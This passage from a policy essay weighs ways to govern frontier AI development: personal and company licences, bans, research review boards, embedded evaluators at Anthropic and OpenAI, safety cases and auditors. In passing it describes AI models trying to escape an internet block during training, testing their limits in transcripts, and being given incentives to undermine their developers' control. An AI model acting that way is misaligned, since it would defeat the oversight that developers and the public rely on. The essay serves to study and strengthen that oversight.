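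If Congress passes a law requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept it. Keeping AI research secret would be much harder. A government order that stops people from publishing is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case six months later when others published similar information. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

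A personal licence would be most likely to survive a legal challenge if engineers needed it to start a large training run or handle a model's weights, but not to write, teach or publish. Limiting the licence this way would also be better for safety, because a law that let only licensed people publish AI research would silence many of the outsiders who find licence-holders' mistakes.

### Licensing companies, approving models or banning both

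Most licensing proposals in Washington have concerned companies and models. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies developing advanced models. Congress enacted neither proposal.

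Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, feared that these proposals would lead to a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on as before without real liability when their systems went wrong. Personal licences could have the same effect. Under Sharma's malpractice rule, an engineer who followed professional custom would be fairly safe in court, and her employer would presumably try to cite her compliance in its own defence. Congress could reduce this danger by stating that a company's liability doesn't depend on whether its engineers held licences or followed custom.

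| What the law controls | What officials can examine | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Individual engineers | Knowledge, past conduct and signed approvals | Pressure from managers who need no licence |
| Companies | Security, staffing and internal rules | A careless engineer in a well-run company |
| Models before release | Test results for a particular model | Accidents during training and internal use |
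| Forbidden projects | Whether a project crosses the legal line | Secret projects, and dangerous work just below the line |

The table suggests that company and personal licences would work best together, as they do in aviation, where both an airline and its pilots need certificates. If Congress could pass only one, a company licence would be more useful, because companies set the deadlines, own the computers and are few enough to inspect. But only a personal licence could bar an engineer who breaks the rules at one laboratory from doing the same job at the next.

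The British and American bills of 2026 to prohibit superintelligence do not distinguish between people, though the American one would also require permits for less advanced systems. The main argument for a ban over licensing is that a licence assumes there is an acceptable way to do the work. A medical board can license surgeons because it knows roughly what good surgery is. If nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, a board for AI researchers would have nothing to examine candidates on and should refuse them all.

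The American bill's ten-year exclusion for some offenders is a kind of licence in reverse. Similarly, company directors in Britain need no licence, but a court can disqualify them for two to fifteen years for serious misconduct. Such a system needs no examination and acts only on proven conduct. Its weakness is that it acts only after somebody has done something wrong, and with AGI a first offence could do irreversible harm. It would still be a sensible minimum for a country that rejected personal licences, provided engineers got a fair hearing and could appeal.

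### Building it somewhere else

A doctor who loses her licence in Texas can't easily treat Texan patients from abroad, but an AI laboratory that dislikes American licences can train its model in another country and sell it to Americans over the internet, or not sell it at all. No company is known to have left Texas over software licences, but hardly anyone there needed a licence, so this is weak evidence that AI laboratories would stay.

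Suppose each of five laboratories has a 2% chance of a serious accident every year, and a licence would halve it. If the accidents are independent, the yearly chance of at least one falls from about 10% to 5%. But if one laboratory moves abroad to avoid the licence, and its risk rises to three times the original 2% because nobody there checks its work, the overall chance returns to about 10%. The country would also lose some engineers and the taxes they pay.

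Governments can make leaving less attractive. The United States could require a licensed engineer's signature on any model sold to Americans, wherever the company trained it. It could also apply the rule to American engineers working abroad. Neither measure would stop a foreign government from training a model for its own use. Data centres and advanced chips are much harder to move than people, so an international agreement would work better if it controlled those rather than individual engineers' licences.

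### Signing for the work of machines

A personal licence also assumes that people do the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, which may not have included a proportionate share of the important decisions. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was to some extent rating its own work. Even if the true share was half as large, it had grown quickly, and if a licensing system took five years to build, people might be doing only a small part of the research by the time it was ready.

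Sharma's rule about the final seal could still apply, since the engineer who approved a model would answer for everything in it, including the work of AI agents. If it takes ten minutes to review an hour of an agent's work properly, and agents work six hours for each hour she works, as they did at Anthropic in August, reviewing all of it would take her entire day. At twelve hours, she could review only half of it and would be signing for the rest on trust. Many American states limit how many technicians a pharmacist may supervise, and an AI board could similarly limit how much agents' work one engineer may approve. Laboratories would resist this, because they could then work only as fast as their engineers could review.

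Automation also reduces the number of small choices that depend on a researcher's motives. If an agent selects the 200 prompts for a safety test, it matters less whether the engineer would have looked for harsher ones. People would be left with fewer, larger decisions, such as what the agents should work on, when to stop them and whether to launch. Executives make many of these decisions, and a licence required only of engineers might not cover them.

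The law could require executives to sign as well. Since 2002 the chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their companies' accounts personally, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. A similar rule could require an AI company's chief executive to certify before each launch that he had asked about failed safety checks and knew of none that remained unresolved. Even if he signed out of fear of prison rather than concern for the public, he would have to ask about the checks.

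## Reviewing the research instead of the researcher

A chief executive who has to sign for a launch will ask about failed checks, but he still decides whether to launch. A doctor who wants to try a new drug on people has to send her plan to a committee, which can refuse it however good her motives are. If a committee like that could stop dangerous AI projects, it might matter much less why anybody wanted to run them.

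### From protocol to approval

In the United States the committee is an institutional review board, or IRB. Congress set up the modern system in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. A board has at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. It works roughly like this:

1. *Protocol.* The researcher describes whom she will recruit, what she will do to them, what could go wrong and how she will get their consent.
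2. *Sorting.* Low-risk studies, such as most anonymous surveys, are exempt or go to a single reviewer. The rest go to the full board.
3. *Decision.* The board approves the study, asks for changes or refuses it. Members have to agree that the risks are as low as is practical and that the likely benefits justify them. Anyone with a conflict of interest stays out of the decision, and the institution's managers can't overrule a refusal.
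4. *Monitoring.* The researcher has to report unexpected harm and get permission before changing the plan. The board looks at riskier studies again at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

Institutions usually appoint their own review boards, so members often review their colleagues' work. The boards mostly see what the researcher sends them, but they can stop the work, which hardly anyone who reviews AI can do.

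Most AI development falls outside these rules. They protect living people whom a researcher interacts with or whose private information she uses, and a test of whether a model can get round an internet block involves no such people. They also apply mainly to research that the government pays for or that supports an application to sell a drug or medical device. In 2012 Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw in their news feeds to find out whether this affected their moods. Two researchers at Cornell University worked on the resulting paper, but Cornell's board decided that it had nothing to review, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

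Even when a board has authority over an AI study, under federal rules it should not count the long-range effects of applying the findings as a risk. This keeps boards from blocking a study because they dislike the policies it might support. But it also means that if 50 volunteers chat with a new model, the board is supposed to consider the risks to those 50 and not to the millions of people the model might harm later.

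### Research that could start a pandemic

Biologists have a closer equivalent, because some of their experiments endanger people who never volunteered. They use the term "dual-use research" for work that could help people do harm as well as good. By 2011, two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The US government had paid for the work, but its biosecurity advisory board examined it only when the teams wanted to publish. The board asked them to leave out details, then changed its mind after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

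Since then the government has wanted review to start earlier. Its policies have differed in detail, but they start with the scientist checking whether her experiment involves a listed germ and a listed effect, such as making the germ spread more easily. If it does, a committee at her institution assesses the danger and draws up a plan to reduce it, which the funding agency has to accept. The health department also reviews a few of the most dangerous proposals.

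On 5 May 2025, the day before a broader version of this system was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order required agencies to suspend funding, at least until a new policy was ready, for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or contagious. The White House science office had 120 days to write that policy and missed the deadline. Under the order, institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

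This penalty works on universities, which depend on grants, but not on a laboratory funded by investors. The order asked for a separate plan to cover privately funded work. The need was already clear in 2022, when scientists at Boston University gave the original Covid virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant. A university committee and the city's health commission had approved the experiment. Officials at the National Institutes of Health said they should have heard about it beforehand, and the university answered that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to tell them.

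### A board for AI research

More than a decade ago, Yampolskiy and Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* proposed review boards for AI research, modelled on those in medicine. AI experts trained in the ethics of advanced systems would read each proposal and decide whether it was narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow work could go ahead. If a project might lead to AGI, the board could require supervision, limit its funding, or ban it partly or completely. The board would encourage AGI safety research, unless the research itself was too dangerous.

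Sorting projects by risk is difficult. Yampolskiy and Fox give spellchecking as an example of narrow AI that poses no threat. A program that predicts the next word in a sentence would have looked much the same to a board in 2015, yet today's most general models grew out of such programs. A board that classified projects only at the start would have approved it. To catch the later risk, the board would have had to review the project again each time the developers made the model larger, as medical boards do each year with a risky trial.

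The two authors say medical boards have regulated experiments despite "limited formal enforcement power", and biologists have largely kept to the guidelines they agreed at Asilomar in 1975. Both precedents are encouraging about university scientists but less so about states, since the Soviet Union was secretly using genetic engineering to develop weapons while Western biologists followed their guidelines.

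The usual objection to review boards is that they slow careful laboratories and let less careful ones get ahead. Suppose that, without review, a careful laboratory is certain to build AGI before a careless one, and that the chance of disaster is 5% if the careful laboratory builds it first and 20% if the careless one does. A board's advice would cut the careful laboratory's risk to 3%, but the delay would give its competitor a chance *x* of overtaking it. The overall risk would then be 3% plus 17% of *x*, so review would reduce the overall risk only if *x* is below about 12%.

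The objection is therefore strong against voluntary boards when the race is close, but much weaker against a compulsory board that covers every large training run in a country, because both laboratories would have to wait and the careless one would get the advice too. Such a board, like a national licence, would still not cover foreign competitors.

### A university, a conference and two company boards

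Stanford has come closest to trying the idea, with its Ethics and Society Review (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021). Researchers who want money from a large AI grant programme at the university have to write a short statement of how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for improvements, and the programme pays nothing until the review is complete.

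The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. The issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, people the researchers had failed to consult, dual use, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who took part in the evaluation, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, though the sample was small and the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. All of the participants were willing to go through the process again, but people may speak kindly of a panel whose approval they need for their next grant. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that review can change a project while changes are easy to make, though they don't show whether it would do so at a company with a launch date.

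NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, reviewed research after it was finished. In 2020 it required authors to discuss the possible effects of their work on society, including bad ones. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for ethics reviewers, who received 13 of more than 9,000 submissions. The next year the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. A conference can refuse to publish a paper, but the authors can still post it online themselves.

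The same conference has measured how often its ordinary reviewers agree. In 2021 the organisers gave 882 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23% of them. About half the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Those reviewers were judging the quality of papers, which their field has done for decades. A board judging whether a training run is safe would have less experience to draw on, and a developer could exploit disagreement between boards if it could resubmit to another one.

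Companies have appointed ethics boards too. In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to a council that was to meet four times that year and advise it on its use of AI. The council would have reviewed only what Google chose to show it and would have had no power to stop anything. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google abolished the council nine days after announcing it.

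The ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, lasted longer. In 2022 it voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 21 people at a Texas school, and Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones anyway, to protect schools. Nine members resigned, which led Axon to pause the project, but a board can use mass resignation only once.

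### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until 2026, outsiders who tested a frontier model usually got it shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September Dario Amodei promised to put independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models in training, follow the decisions about them and talk to staff.

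Accenture, a consulting company, was the first evaluator Anthropic named. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already had a joint business group. Some evaluators had published an open letter against that kind of tie.

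METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is more independent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that it takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and public grants. In August METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic had become more open in the talks.

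OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. The table sets out the main terms that the companies and evaluators have described.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise |
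| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material on chemical and biological weapons for one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions; OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after redactions |
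| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, with approved models, documents and researchers | Its findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms disappointed many safety researchers. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm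 something. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but says the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. This seems right, because employees who couldn't read their colleagues' messages or talk freely to most of them would find it hard to do their jobs.

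Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because both AI companies choose their evaluators, while banks don't choose their examiners. A regulator can also order a bank to change course, but none of the terms the AI companies have described lets an evaluator stop a training run or a launch. The companies present embedded evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down. It avoids the usual objection that review boards are slow because it leaves out the power that made them slow.

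Evaluators who can publish still have some influence, because politicians, customers and courts can act on what they report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on development decisions.

### Approval before training

A body that approved training runs could review safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so that a company would explain why a model is safe enough to train as well as to release. OpenAI has since called for safety cases before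 frontier training, and describes its outside assessments as a complement to its own safety cases.

A laboratory might argue in its case that a training run won't produce a model that escapes. It would have to show that its internet block works, that its monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could halt the run in time. The engineer's 4 failures in 200 trials would contradict the claim that the block works, and everyone would know which part of the argument had failed. Apollo is taking a similar approach at OpenAI, where it is checking four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to undermine their developers' control.

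The main advantage of a safety case is that the developer has to show the work is safe, whereas normally a critic has to show it is dangerous. But if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, no developer could make a safety case for one, which is the same obstacle that licences face.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that a proper safety case would have revealed the danger. BAE Systems had completed a safety case the year before, but had left more than 40% of the hazards open and hadn't told its customer how many. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the case without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for more than thirty years. An AI company could easily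 assume a new model is safe because its earlier models caused no disaster.

The White House accord of September 2026 sets a lower standard than a safety case. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Each company chooses its own auditor and negotiates what the auditor sees, and the auditor can't stop anything. The accord has still had some effect, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its new programme supports its commitments under the accord. But Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI mentioned the accord and not Altman's stronger promise. The accord may therefore have given the company an easier standard to meet.

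Illinois will require large developers to be audited every year from 2028. But a training run can begin and end between two audits, so an auditor would often be reporting on a danger that had passed or a model that was already in use. And if developers hire the auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose a customer.

California's registry of AI auditors gives credentials to the people who check AI systems rather than those who build them. This is more practical than licensing researchers in one respect, because an auditor who fails to qualify doesn't hold up anyone's research. A registry could also make it harder for auditors who approve reports without reading them to find new clients. But it shares a weakness that the ACM saw in licensing software engineers, because the public may take registration as a sign that an auditor knows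 how to show that an AI is safe. Registration alone also doesn't give an auditor access to a laboratory or the power to halt a training run.

### Can review replace good motives?

Review can correct mistakes that good motives can't. Martin would have told a board that he planned to cut the containment test to three days, because he thought he was right. The board could have refused, and no harm would have come from his concern for the sick. Selecting researchers for ethical motivation would have let him through. Review also works on Helen, who will answer every question on the form because a false answer could cost her the bonus.

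Review can't make motives unnecessary, though, unless reviewers hear about the problems, and they often don't.

In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania that review boards and federal officials had approved. Afterwards the Food and Drug Administration said the researchers had failed to report promptly that earlier patients had suffered serious side effects, and had treated Gelsinger even though his blood tests were outside the trial's limits. The boards had considerable power, but they could use it only if they knew about such problems.

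If staff tell reviewers about a share *d* of the problems they know of, and reviewers recognise a share *c* of those as dangerous, the review catches a share *dc* of the known problems. When *d* is 50% and *c* is 80%, it catches 40%. In this example, getting staff to disclose 90% of problems would help more than making the reviewers perfect, because it would raise the share caught to 72% rather than 50%.

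Reviewers can depend less on candour if they search for evidence themselves, and this method works even if everyone at the company is selfish. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied all the non-public evidence, which consisted of existing documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. At OpenAI, METR will be able to choose what to search for in the records of a training run. If 300 of the run's transcripts show the model testing its limits, and METR reads a random 1% of all the transcripts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 300. If there are only 10, the chance is just under 10%.

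Who chooses the interviewees matters in the same way. Suppose 5 of 100 engineers know about a serious fault. Evaluators who pick 20 at random have a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. If the company picks the 20, it could leave out all five.

The work also takes time that evaluators may not get. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators also can't tell from the records how a model would have done on a harsher check that nobody ran.

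A good evaluator therefore still needs employees who will tell her where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, Formosa Deportiva reports. Korbak had been the technical contact for the people investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and disputed Balesni's account. Balesni also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An employee who talks to an evaluator in those circumstances probably has motives other than money.

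Reviewers have motives too. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published the results of an undercover test of medical review boards. Its investigators invented a company and a surgical gel, then sent three private, fee-charging boards a plan to test the gel on people. Two boards refused the plan, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. Researchers can choose among such boards, so a board that refuses too often may lose business.

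Reviewers can face pressures other than money. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, what had gone wrong with its supervision. His report described a culture in which people were reluctant to disagree, and examiners who deferred to the banks they supervised, even though they were public employees whom the banks hadn't chosen. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic use the company's laptops and offices and work beside people who share many of their worries about AI. This will help them understand what they see, but may make them slower to think badly of it.

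Rules can remove the more obvious temptations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. Checking whether six evaluators own shares is much easier than checking whether 5,000 researchers care about strangers. But an evaluator without shares still makes as many small choices as a researcher does, and has to decide whether to publish a finding that might lose her organisation its access next year. Hardly anyone will be able to check those decisions.
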